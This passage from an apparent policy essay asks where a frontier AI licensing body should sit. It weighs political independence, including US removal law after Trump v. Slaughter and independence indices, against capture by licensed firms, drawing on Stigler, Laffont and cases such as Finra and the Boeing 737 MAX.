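| Removal | Dismiss the head, or hint at it | Dismissal only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty |
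| Budget | Cut the money for the engineers assessing the application | Fees, or a fund outside the annual budget |
| Review of rules | Hold back a security rule until the office weakens it | Exemption from central review |
| Litigation | Decline to defend a refusal in court | The regulator's own lawyers and right to sue |
| Ministerial direction | Order approval, or tell the office to give weight to growth | A ban on directions, or a duty to publish them |

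Control over litigation is probably the least familiar way for a president to influence a regulator. Justice Department lawyers represent many American agencies in court. If the office refused the licence and Larkspur sued, the department, which answers to the president, could settle on Larkspur's terms. A statute can give a regulator its own lawyers, but a unit inside a host regulator would probably have to share the host's.

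A government can use most of the same methods to keep a licence from a company it dislikes. Withholding a licence is easier than securing one, because a firm may not proceed until the office acts. If only the head of the office can sign licences, a president can block every applicant by leaving that post vacant, without giving a reason.

### Why protection from dismissal is not enough

American lawyers have long considered an agency independent if the president can dismiss its head only for cause, which usually means "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that this test misses much of what matters. Congress often creates an independent agency so that it can resist well-organised interests, but a lobby that cannot influence the agency through the president can go through Congress, which can threaten the agency's funding even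 if its head is protected from dismissal. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, recalled such a threat when the agency tried to make rules on the independence of auditors.

Barkow named two other traditional features of independent agencies: a board of several members, and exemption from review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that checks the costs and benefits of new rules. Politics can still affect a board's decisions. In one study she cites, partisanship accounted for roughly three-quarters of the FCC's split votes.

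She recommended paying more attention to five other factors: where an agency's money comes from, who may serve in it and where they may work afterwards, its relations with other federal agencies, its relations with the states, and its political resources, such as influential supporters or the ability to produce information that sways opinion. Several of these depend on where a licensing office sits. A unit inside a larger regulator can use that regulator's money and contacts, while a standalone body would have to build up its own. But the standalone body could publish an awkward test result without first persuading a board that has other priorities.

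### Measuring independence

Political scientists have tried to measure these protections. The best-known index for regulators, by Fabrizio Gilardi, scores a regulator's statute on the status of its head and board, its duties to government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each item is scored from 0 to 1, and the index is the average. For example, a statute scores highest on dismissal if nobody can dismiss the regulator's head, lower if ministers can do so only for reasons unrelated to policy, and lower still if they can do so for many reasons.

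Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared 17 countries and seven sectors to explain why governments give up control of regulators. He proposed that a government may want its promises to be believable over the long term, or may fear that its successors will reverse its policy.

The index measures only what the law provides. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether regulators with stronger legal protection are more independent in practice. They collected the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 West European regulators, in fields such as telecoms, energy, medicines and financial markets. They then calculated two figures for each regulator. Turnover is 1 divided by the average tenure in years, so an average of five years gives 0.2. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that a change of chief executive followed within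 six months. Hanretty and Koop put both on a common scale and combined them:

actual independence = 1 − (standardised turnover + standardised vulnerability) / 2

To measure formal independence, they used Gilardi's data but replaced his simple average with a statistical model that gives more weight to items that separate strongly protected regulators from weakly protected ones. Rules on fixed terms and on holding other public offices were informative. The source of funding had almost no weight, which means only that it is a poor predictor of a regulator's other legal protections, not that money is unimportant. They dropped the questions about who appoints the head and board because the answers did not fit the pattern of the rest.

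Formal independence had a modest effect on actual independence. A rise of one standard deviation in formal independence increased actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. An equivalent improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had roughly twice the effect. Regulators were also more independent in countries where more political actors had to agree before the government could act. On these estimates, moving a regulator from the weakest legal protection in the sample to the strongest would add about one point, less than half the gap of almost 2.25 between the Greek and German financial markets regulators.

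The result is less secure than it looks. Without the controls for country differences, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government, the effect of formal independence was not quite significant even at the 10 per cent level. Tenure is also an imperfect measure of independence, since a chief executive who always obeys ministers may last as long as one they leave alone. Still, some departures were political. British ministers declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading in 2000, and some observers told the *Financial Times* that the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired investigations.

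The index does not record whether a regulator has one job or several. The study therefore supports writing protections into the statute but gives no reason to prefer a standalone body to a well-protected unit.

### What an American statute can still protect

In the United States, Congress can no longer rely on the most familiar protection, a rule that the president may dismiss an agency's members only for cause. The Supreme Court upheld this rule for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", not executive. Congress gave similar protection to the members of dozens of other bodies.

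In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring independent agencies to submit significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), consult the White House on their priorities, and follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The American Enterprise Institute thought the order arguably formalised existing practice and might improve decisions, since independent agencies had often lagged in economic analysis. OIRA reviews rules, so it would review the criteria for a frontier licence but probably not the decision on Larkspur.

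The following month Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overrules whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's name.

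The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect commissioners from dismissal by the president if their agency does the kind of work a frontier AI licensing body would do. A new standalone commission would therefore be no safer from such dismissals than the FTC or the Environmental Protection Agency.

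The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted 5–4 to leave in place an injunction that keeps Governor Lisa Cook in office while her case continues, according to Ballotpedia. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding protection for the Fed's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator has no such tradition, and it could not easily gain the same protection by becoming part of the Fed. In 2010 Congress placed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inside the Federal Reserve System and let it draw money from the Fed instead of the annual budget, but the Supreme Court still struck down its director's protection from dismissal in 2020. In February 2025 an acting director whom Trump had chosen announced that he would not request the bureau's next instalment from the Fed. The bureau's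 place in the Fed and its separate funding did little to keep it independent once the president controlled its head.

The ruling leaves two openings for a licensing regime. The first concerns "inferior officers", whom a more senior official supervises. The Court did not decide how far Congress may protect them from removal, and the head of a ring-fenced unit might be one. But before *Slaughter* the Court had described the exception for inferior officers as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking authority, a description that hardly fits someone who decides on frontier licences.

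The second opening is more promising. The Court accepts that some offices have no executive power, and Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes a line that allows Congress to set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". An evaluator that only tested models and reported to Congress might therefore keep leaders who are protected from dismissal. This would be a reason specific to the United States to separate testing from licensing.

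Congress can also require Senate consent for the head of an AI office, which the FRONTIER Act does not. It can require a quorum, so that a commission with too many empty seats cannot act, or a supermajority, so that the president's party needs a vote from the other side. The effect of these rules depends on the commission's powers. Without a quorum, a licensing commission could approve nothing and new frontier training would stop, whereas a commission that can only halt dangerous models would be unable to stop developers from carrying on. Congress could require a supermajority to grant a licence and a simple majority to suspend one. It should base both thresholds on all seats, including vacant ones, since a president can now dismiss the minority members.

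Barkow cites research showing that between 1947 and 1990 Congress created independent agencies more often under divided government. After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer use a commission as it once did to keep power from a president of the opposing party.

The president could also influence an industry-funded body under the SEC, because he can probably now dismiss the SEC commissioners who would supervise it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the body's tests would produce findings of national security value, and that if it handled them badly, it could in effect become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies. They propose that a small group with security clearances pass on information about threats, but that the government not write the tests.

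### Delegation in the EU and steering in Britain

EU law restricts how much discretion a separate agency may have. The rule comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 case about levies on steel firms. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two bodies set up under Belgian private law run a scrap-metal subsidy scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to review, but not discretion so wide that using it amounted to making policy.

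The court applied the rule more generously in January 2014. An EU regulation had given the European Securities and Markets Authority emergency power to restrict short selling, which is a bet that a price will fall. The United Kingdom asked the court to annul that power and lost. The agency could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary.

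An EU licensing agency could probably refuse a licence on grounds that the legislature had carefully spelled out. A bare test of "unacceptable risk" might leave the agency too much discretion, and nobody yet knows how to write a much more precise test for frontier models. A licensing unit inside the Commission would avoid this problem, because the Commission would hold the power. EU law therefore gives designers a reason to place licensing inside a political institution.

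Britain has no equivalent of either rule. A later Parliament can undo any protection that Parliament gives a regulator. Officials use the term "arm's-length body" for a public body that works at some distance from ministers, but that distance varies a lot. An executive agency is legally part of its department. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a department without a minister, and Ofcom is a corporation with its own statute.

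British ministers often get what they want from regulators without issuing a formal order. They send the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a non-binding "strategic steer", and in 2025 they used it to ask for more attention to economic growth. The CMA's chair had left that January, after ministers decided they wanted someone who shared this aim. They appointed a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair.

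Ministers have stronger powers over Ofcom. Under the Online Safety Act, they can set priorities that Ofcom must take into account and direct it to change a draft code of practice on grounds such as national security or public safety. Almost any rule about a frontier model could fall under one of those grounds. If Parliament gave licensing to Ofcom on the same terms, ministers could intervene in the rules from the start.

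### Large hosts and small bodies

A regulator's size may give it some protection from ministers that the law does not. Ministers could hardly abolish Ofcom without finding someone else to license broadcasters and manage the radio spectrum. Fewer people would miss a small body with a clear remit. In March 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and move most of its work to the much larger Financial Conduct Authority.

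But a large regulator can survive and still lose its independence. The FTC has existed since 1914 and enforces about 80 statutes, yet the president dismissed the members he disagreed with. Its breadth counted against it in *Slaughter*, where Roberts cited its reach across the economy in concluding that it exercises executive power.

A regulator with many duties also gives politicians more to quarrel about. The threat that Levitt described put the SEC's funding at risk over one set of rules. If a host regulator refused Larkspur a licence, a government could threaten the regulator's broadband programme, and its board might give way on the licence to protect its other work. A dispute over online speech could also lead to budget cuts that leave the AI unit without its engineers. A standalone body could still lose funding, but only over its own decisions.

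There is little statistical evidence on either claim. Hanretty and Koop did not measure agency size. They found no effect of political salience, but they measured it by the importance of the ministry linked to each regulator, which is a crude guide to the salience of any one dispute. They also cite research by Ringquist and colleagues (2003), which found that salience was one of the main reasons American legislators intervened in agency decisions. Frontier AI is salient enough that a small regulator would probably not escape notice.

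Small offices can also gain allies over time. Daniel Carpenter's history of American agencies between 1862 and 1928 traces their autonomy to the reputations they built among many different groups. Some of the bureaus that succeeded were inside cabinet departments, so an office can earn this protection without being a separate institution. But building a reputation takes years, and a new AI office may face its first serious dispute sooner. On the whole, a large host seems better at protecting the office's existence than its decisions.

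### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company responded by temporarily disabling two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The block was much harsher than the voluntary review outlined in an earlier Trump order. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model and AI-related shares fell. Eastland and Cook reported that officials were by then hurrying to give the industry more clarity. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Within a few months, the administration had moved from voluntary review to a block, and then towards a plan for industry-backed standards.

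The argument for this kind of control is speed. When the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, the government could act without waiting for a new statute or a long hearing. The drawback is that a developer cannot tell what standard its next model must meet. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* argues similarly that White House review of agencies can make policy more consistent across government, but adds uncertainty even when the policies are sound, because it ties rules to shifting political priorities.

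An independent licensing body would not have prevented the June restrictions by itself. Export controls are a separate power, and a developer with a valid release licence would still have to obey them. To make a licence dependable, Congress would have to limit the government's use of other powers to restrict a licensed model on safety grounds, or require the licensing body to make a finding first. The FRONTIER Act would limit some of those powers, but it would leave the Commerce Secretary in charge of emergency restrictions.

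### Acceptable risk as a political choice

There is a good argument for leaving some of this power with politicians. Two engineers can agree on the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they differ on how much danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Engineering cannot settle that question. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Voters can punish a president for a reckless approval but cannot vote out a commissioner with a seven-year term.

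*Key issues accountability and independence*, a British guide to regulation, accepts that many regulatory decisions are essentially political, because they may prohibit behaviour that would otherwise be legal. It also reports that regulation works better when regulators can make long-term decisions free from political interference, and that delegating decisions helps politicians avoid blame. The last point slightly weakens the argument from accountability, because ministers who have the final say may still prefer to make someone else appear responsible.

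The best answer seems to be the Commons committee's division of roles, in which ministers set the acceptable level of risk and a regulator applies it. This works only if ministers set the standard in general terms and in advance. A minister who could rewrite it while Larkspur's application was pending would in effect be deciding the application. The statute could therefore require ministers to publish any change some months before it takes effect. It could also allow them to suspend a licence briefly in an emergency, with published reasons, but never to grant one.

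A harder problem is that ministers may set a standard that nobody can measure. If they allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, the regulator would have no rigorous way to tell whether Larkspur's model met that limit. The regulator would then largely decide for itself how much risk was acceptable. It should have to publish its reasoning, so that ministers could see how it interpreted the standard and change the wording for later applicants.

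A ring-fenced unit within a general regulator could work this way as well as a standalone body could, provided that the host's board could not overrule it on safety. In the United States, the president could still dismiss an official who applied the standard honestly. The written standard would then be a more important safeguard, because a court can set aside an approval that ignores it, whoever signed the licence. For this to work, the statute would have to let someone other than the applicant sue.

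## Capture by the companies being licensed

A licensing body that is independent of ministers may still be captured, meaning that its decisions come to serve the companies it licenses instead of the public. The modern theory of regulatory capture began with Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, although he never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in their commentary *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

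Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or help fix prices. He thought an industry would often prefer limits on entry to a subsidy, because new firms would otherwise enter and share the subsidy. By 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. A frontier AI licence would also control which companies could enter the market.

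Small groups tend to win such favours because they have reason to pay attention. A rule that costs each voter a few dollars a year is not worth a voter's time to study, but the firms that gain from it will spend heavily to get it. Stigler conjectured that a concentrated industry, which frontier AI is, can spend more on such a campaign because fewer of its members can leave the cost to others. His own data gave only modest support. He compared the years when American states began to license 11 occupations, expecting larger and more urban occupations to have succeeded earlier. Every statistically significant result pointed that way, but more than half of his results were not significant. A later critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

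Stigler thought preaching to regulators was useless. To make a commission act differently, he wrote, reformers would have to change its political support and reward its members for something other than service to the industry. If he was right, moving an AI licensing office to another institution helps prevent capture only if the move changes who supports the office or what advances its leaders' careers.

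A licence can favour large firms even when they haven't captured the licensing body. The economist Sam Peltzman points out that big drug companies bear the cost of the FDA's safety trials far more easily than small innovators do, even if the trials are worth having (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). So if a frontier AI licence shut out smaller developers, that would not prove that the larger ones had captured the licensing body.

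### What would count as evidence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that commentators diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, because he expected it to grow friendlier with age and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

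Carpenter and Moss are equally doubtful about a later argument by the economist Kip Viscusi. He noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace rule on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as an obstacle to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia, public support for the rule, or the general difficulty of changing American law could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

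Carpenter and Moss's definition requires regulation to turn consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Since people disagree about what the public interest is, Carpenter suggested in ProMarket measuring the departure against what the statute was meant to achieve. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good but less than it could. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss doubt any case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest.

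By this standard, a licensing office's approval of nine in ten applications would not be evidence for or against capture, because developers may apply only when they expect to succeed. There would be a serious case that the office had been captured if its engineers advised against Larkspur's release licence on a ground written into the statute, Larkspur's executives then met the head of the office, and the head approved the licence without any new evidence. Outsiders could make that case only if the law required the office to keep and eventually publish its staff's recommendations and records of its meetings with applicants.

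The test gives a standalone body one advantage. If its statute has a single purpose, departures from it are fairly easy to see. A general regulator with duties to promote investment, competition and safety can usually justify a lenient decision under one of those duties.

### How companies influence a regulator

The most direct study of the AI industry is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what a captured policy would look like, which companies were seeking influence, and how. The experts worried mostly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten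 mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

These counts come from only 17 interviews, and they show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The study also could not examine a frontier licensing office, because none existed. It does suggest that much of the influence comes before a regulator starts work on any case. By the time Larkspur applies, its industry may already have helped decide which dangers the office tests for, and that would be as true of an office inside Ofcom as of a standalone one.

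Discussions of capture often focus on regulators who leave for jobs in the industry. In 2011 an FCC commissioner, Meredith Attwell Baker, left to join the cable company Comcast. Carpenter and Moss note that she had cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions, and they treat capture there as plausible but unproved. The FCC's broad remit did not prevent the move. In *A theory of soft capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2010) say that the evidence for the "revolving door" is weak in general, since only a small fraction of regulators' staff seek or obtain jobs in the industry. Frontier AI could be an exception, because few other employers need engineers who can assess frontier models. But that would be true whether the licensing body stood alone or was part of a larger regulator.

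Agrell and Gautier think dependence on companies for information is a more common problem. In their model, a government pays a regulator to investigate a firm. The regulator can do the work itself, at a cost, or the firm can give it a less accurate study for free. The government cannot tell who produced the study it receives or how good it is. The regulator therefore passes on the firm's version to save the expense, and the firm benefits from the inaccuracy without bribing or threatening anyone. The government can prevent this by paying the regulator more and tying the payment to good results, but it may decide that this costs too much.

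When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration regulated vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastics, it relied on industry consultants who put the cost of compliance at $1 billion. Firms actually spent between $228 million and $278 million. Sweden's electricity regulator had to supervise 180 distribution companies. The government told it to write rules on service quality, and in 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme from the industry's association. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's proposal still drew on the structure and payments in the industry's scheme.

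With every application, a licensing office would be tempted to rely on the company's own evidence. Instead of spending two months testing Larkspur's model for hacking ability, for example, it could accept the report Larkspur had already prepared. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those firms for it. Ministers could reduce the problem by having a separate evaluator repeat a random sample of the tests.

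Capture through shared assumptions is harder to detect. A licensing office may recruit engineers who trained in the same laboratories as the applicants' staff and consider the same test scores meaningful. If both sides assume that a benchmark measures danger, nobody will ask whether it does. A general regulator may do a little better because its board would include people from other fields who could ask, though they would be less able to judge the answer.

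### One industry or several

The legal scholar Jonathan Macey made the best-known argument against single-industry regulators in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992). He argued that a legislature's choice of whom an agency will oversee determines much of the agency's later behaviour. An agency that oversees one industry hears mainly from that industry, and its importance depends on how well the industry does. If it oversees several industries, it hears from groups with opposing interests, so no single group can easily dominate it.

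A frontier licensing body looks like an extreme case. It might have six licensees, all of which could afford a permanent team of lawyers and engineers to deal with it. Its staff would meet the same people every month. If two of the six left the market, much of the body's work would disappear, so its leaders might hesitate to refuse a licence to a company in financial trouble.

But the six would also be rivals. If the office delayed Larkspur's release by three months, its competitors would gain three months of sales, and they would have the expertise to point out weaknesses in Larkspur's safety case. The six would agree mostly about the general rules, such as how high to set the compute threshold, how much testing to require, and whether to allow open models. Capture by the industry as a whole is therefore more likely in the office's rules than in its individual decisions, and a legislature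 trying to prevent it should focus on the rules.

Other groups would also take an interest. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central government regulator for AI. He notes that capture need not involve corruption, and that professions threatened by AI may press such a regulator too. Their pressure would run against the developers'. Businesses that buy AI services would not always side with the developers either. Stigler found that people in licensed occupations worked for business enterprises less often than people in unlicensed ones. His explanation was that employers had an incentive to resist a licence that raised their costs. A bank that pays for three competing models has a similar reason to object if the office starts keeping competitors out.

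Macey's remedy also works less well for AI than it first appears, because it requires the other industries a regulator oversees to want something different on the same question. Broadcasters, phone companies and postal operators would compete with AI developers for the attention of Ofcom's board, but they have no particular view on whether Larkspur's model can help someone make a pathogen. Putting licensing in Ofcom would reduce the developers' share of the board's time without adding anyone who opposed them on safety.

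### Splitting the inspection between two offices

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) offers a different argument for separation by showing that dividing supervision among several self-interested regulators can make each of them harder to bribe. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) explains the mechanism and sets out a close variant of the model, developed with Mathieu Meleu.

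In one model, a government buys a public service from a monopoly that knows its costs better than the government does. If the firm's costs are low, it gains by hiding this, because the government then pays it as if its costs might be high. A regulator sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which it can suppress but cannot forge. The firm will pay the regulator up to its whole gain to keep the proof secret. To prevent this, the government has to reward the regulator for reporting the proof by at least as much as the bribe would be worth to the regulator.

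Now suppose two regulators investigate separately. A regulator that finds proof does not know whether the other has found it too. If the other reports it, the first regulator's silence is worthless and the firm pays nothing. Each regulator therefore expects a smaller bribe, so a smaller reward is enough to keep it honest.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Larkspur's model has a dangerous hacking ability, and keeping this out of the file is worth $10 million to the firm. Favours such as later consultancy work are worth half as much to the recipient as they cost the firm, so the largest bribe Larkspur would offer is worth $5 million to whoever takes it. Two independent tests each have a 60 per cent chance of revealing the ability.

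| If the ability exists | One office runs both tests | Two offices run one test each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one test reveals it | 84% | 84% |
| Chance that an office's silence keeps it hidden, if the other office is honest | 100% | 40% |
| Average reward needed for each office that finds it | $5 million | $2 million |
| Expected total reward | 0.84 × $5 million = $4.2 million | 2 × 0.6 × $2 million = $2.4 million |

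The government saves $1.8 million. That is the 36 per cent chance that both tests reveal the ability, multiplied by the $5 million value of the bribe:

saving = chance that both find it × value of the bribe to its recipient

The "reward" can be cash, promotion, reputation or anything else that makes honest reporting worthwhile. In the full model, the government also changes how much it buys from the firm, but this is left out of the illustration.

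Under the formula, the saving is zero if the two offices look for entirely different things, because they can never both find the same fact. Separation therefore helps against this kind of capture only if both offices examine the same AI model. Splitting a digital regulator into a telecoms office and an AI office would do nothing to prevent it.

The saving also disappears if the offices collude with each other, since they then behave like one. Laffont calls the assumption that they will not collude the major weakness of this line of argument. Even without collusion, the saving is lost if each office learns the other's findings before deciding whether to bargain with the firm. In the illustration, the total reward then returns to $4.2 million. To guard against this, the two offices should lodge their findings with a third party before they compare them.

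The cost of running a second office could exceed the saving. Laffont also reports an argument, similar to Macey's, that specialised regulators are cheaper to collude with. In the illustration, two offices lose their advantage once a dollar of favours is worth 87.5 cents to a specialist, 1.75 times the 50 cents it is worth to a generalist. Laffont and Martimort's own result holds under different assumptions about the firm's preferences and the order of events, but only if the regulators make "safe" offers, which a firm would accept whatever its private circumstances.

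Requiring approval from two offices can also guard against honest mistakes. Laffont describes a model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which each reviewer sometimes approves a bad project or rejects a good one. If a licence requires approval from two independent reviewers, and each passes 10 per cent of dangerous models and refuses 10 per cent of safe ones, together they pass 1 per cent of dangerous models and refuse 19 per cent of safe ones. Laffont concludes that requiring both approvals is better where bad projects are common and mistakes are very damaging.

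These arguments favour having two bodies test the same model, but they don't favour a standalone licensing body over a unit in a larger regulator. The Commons committee's plan for Britain would keep the AI Security Institute separate from the new regulator, but it would protect against capture in this way only if the regulator could test models itself. If the institute supplied all the technical evidence, a developer would need to win over only the institute.

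### Bargains across several files

Macey argues that overseeing several industries helps protect a regulator from capture, but the industries under a general digital regulator may include the same large technology companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft build AI models and also run search engines, social networks or cloud services, so the regulator would deal with each of them on several matters at once.

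Suppose Larkspur also runs a video site, and Ofcom has spent two years pressing it to check its users' ages. Ofcom's board must also decide whether to license the release of Larkspur's model. Larkspur hints that it could introduce the age checks by the summer, but that a long delay to the model would make them hard to fund. The board may well accept a shorter period of safety testing. Each decision would look reasonable by itself, and no document would connect them. Board members might be right that children gained more from the age checks than the public lost from the shorter testing. But if Parliament had set up frontier licensing to prevent catastrophes, it would not have intended the board to make that trade.

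Developers without other businesses could not offer such a trade. OpenAI and Anthropic would have fewer matters before a general regulator than Google would, so bargains that link separate matters would tend to favour the older platforms. Larkspur's rivals might suspect a bargain even if none had been made.

A general regulator can also have more leverage over companies than a standalone body would. A company that misled Ofcom about a model would risk its reputation in every other case before Ofcom, whereas a standalone body could punish it only in AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether this outweighs the leverage technology companies have over a general regulator. A ring-fenced AI unit within the regulator could keep most of the benefit without the bargaining if the law forbade it to consider an applicant's other dealings with the regulator and gave the regulator's board no vote on licences.

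A standalone body would be easier for critics to watch, though its narrow remit would also make it easier for the industry to dominate its attention. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a utility regulator that may identify with the industry, and whose proposals advocacy groups can challenge at a hearing. How much harm the regulator can do depends partly on how effective those groups are. A small charity could follow every decision of an office that handled six developers, and it would know whom to blame for a bad one. At Ofcom, the same decisions would be mixed in with hundreds about broadcasting, phone contracts and social media.

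Watching an office closely is of limited use if its evidence is secret. Much of Larkspur's file would consist of attack methods and security plans that nobody should publish, so critics would see that the office had granted a licence but not whether the tests supported it. Someone with clearance, such as a parliamentary committee or a standing panel of outside scientists, would need to read the file for them. A standalone body probably has a small advantage over a general regulator in resisting capture if such a review is in place, but almost none otherwise.

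### When the industry pays or staffs the checkers

The plan for an AI body under the SEC would bring industry funding into the regulator. The plan copies Finra, whose board has more public members than industry members. But Nguyen and colleagues report a continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members develop conflicts of interest and the board's attention shifts away from public priorities.

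Finra's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board reviewed how its examiners had missed the fraud of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of bogus certificates of deposit. At least five sources had given credible warnings between 2003 and 2005, but the examiners did not pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities within their remit. The failure can't simply be blamed on Finra's industry funding, because the SEC, a public agency, also failed to stop Stanford. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2010 that its examiners had suspected him since 1997. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case is evidence of bad supervision rather than capture.

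Egan, Matvos and Seru's *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) found that 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders, which suggests weak deterrence. The researchers could measure this only because Finra publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, which is a point in Finra's favour.

The comparison between Finra and an AI licensing body is weakest on the number of firms each would oversee. Finra oversees more than 3,000, so it can offend one without fearing for its budget. If six developers paid equal shares, each would supply about 17 per cent of an AI body's income, and the developers also control its access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit both money and access for several years in one agreement, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. They would also bar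 industry money from funding decisions about what "safe" means, and spend it on shared testing equipment instead.

Credit ratings are a close parallel to developers paying for their own evaluation. Companies that issue bonds pay an agency to rate them, and before the 2008 crisis an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of those ratings reflected honest mistakes about house prices, but the agencies had little incentive to look for such mistakes.

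Larkspur could not shop around in this way if there were one compulsory standards body. The danger is greater under the FRONTIER Act, because each large developer would hire its own licensed auditor. An auditor would lose its licence after a bad enough failure, but that would be too late to prevent the failure. Ball's proposal also relies on several private bodies, which would compete for developers who chose to join, so it would need the safeguards he includes against bodies lowering their standards to attract developers. A simpler protection would be for the government to choose the auditor for each model and set the fee, which the developer would still pay.

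The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can happen when a company supplies the staff. The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing still pays them. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

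In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation described an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the delegated employees who replied had perceived undue pressure. Deceit played a part as well as capture, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements. Soft capture and deceit both succeed because the regulator has no information of its own to compare with the company's account.

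The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft, and because Congress had encouraged it to delegate more. A general transport regulator with the same few dozen officials would have depended on Boeing just as heavily. The case therefore supports Macey less than it first appears to, even though the FAA deals mostly with aviation and the United States has one maker of large airliners. An AI licensing office would be under similar pressure to let Larkspur's engineers do its testing, whether it stood alone or was part of a general regulator. If it let them, it could adopt the safeguards Congress passed in December 2020, which require the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects and bar managers from interfering with their certification work.

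Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's original approval of the Boeing 737 MAX under agreements that avoid duplicate work. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency then did its own review of the redesigned aircraft and set its own conditions before letting it fly again in January 2021. The agency had its own engineers, and neither Boeing nor the US government controlled its budget.

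## Expertise, staff and money

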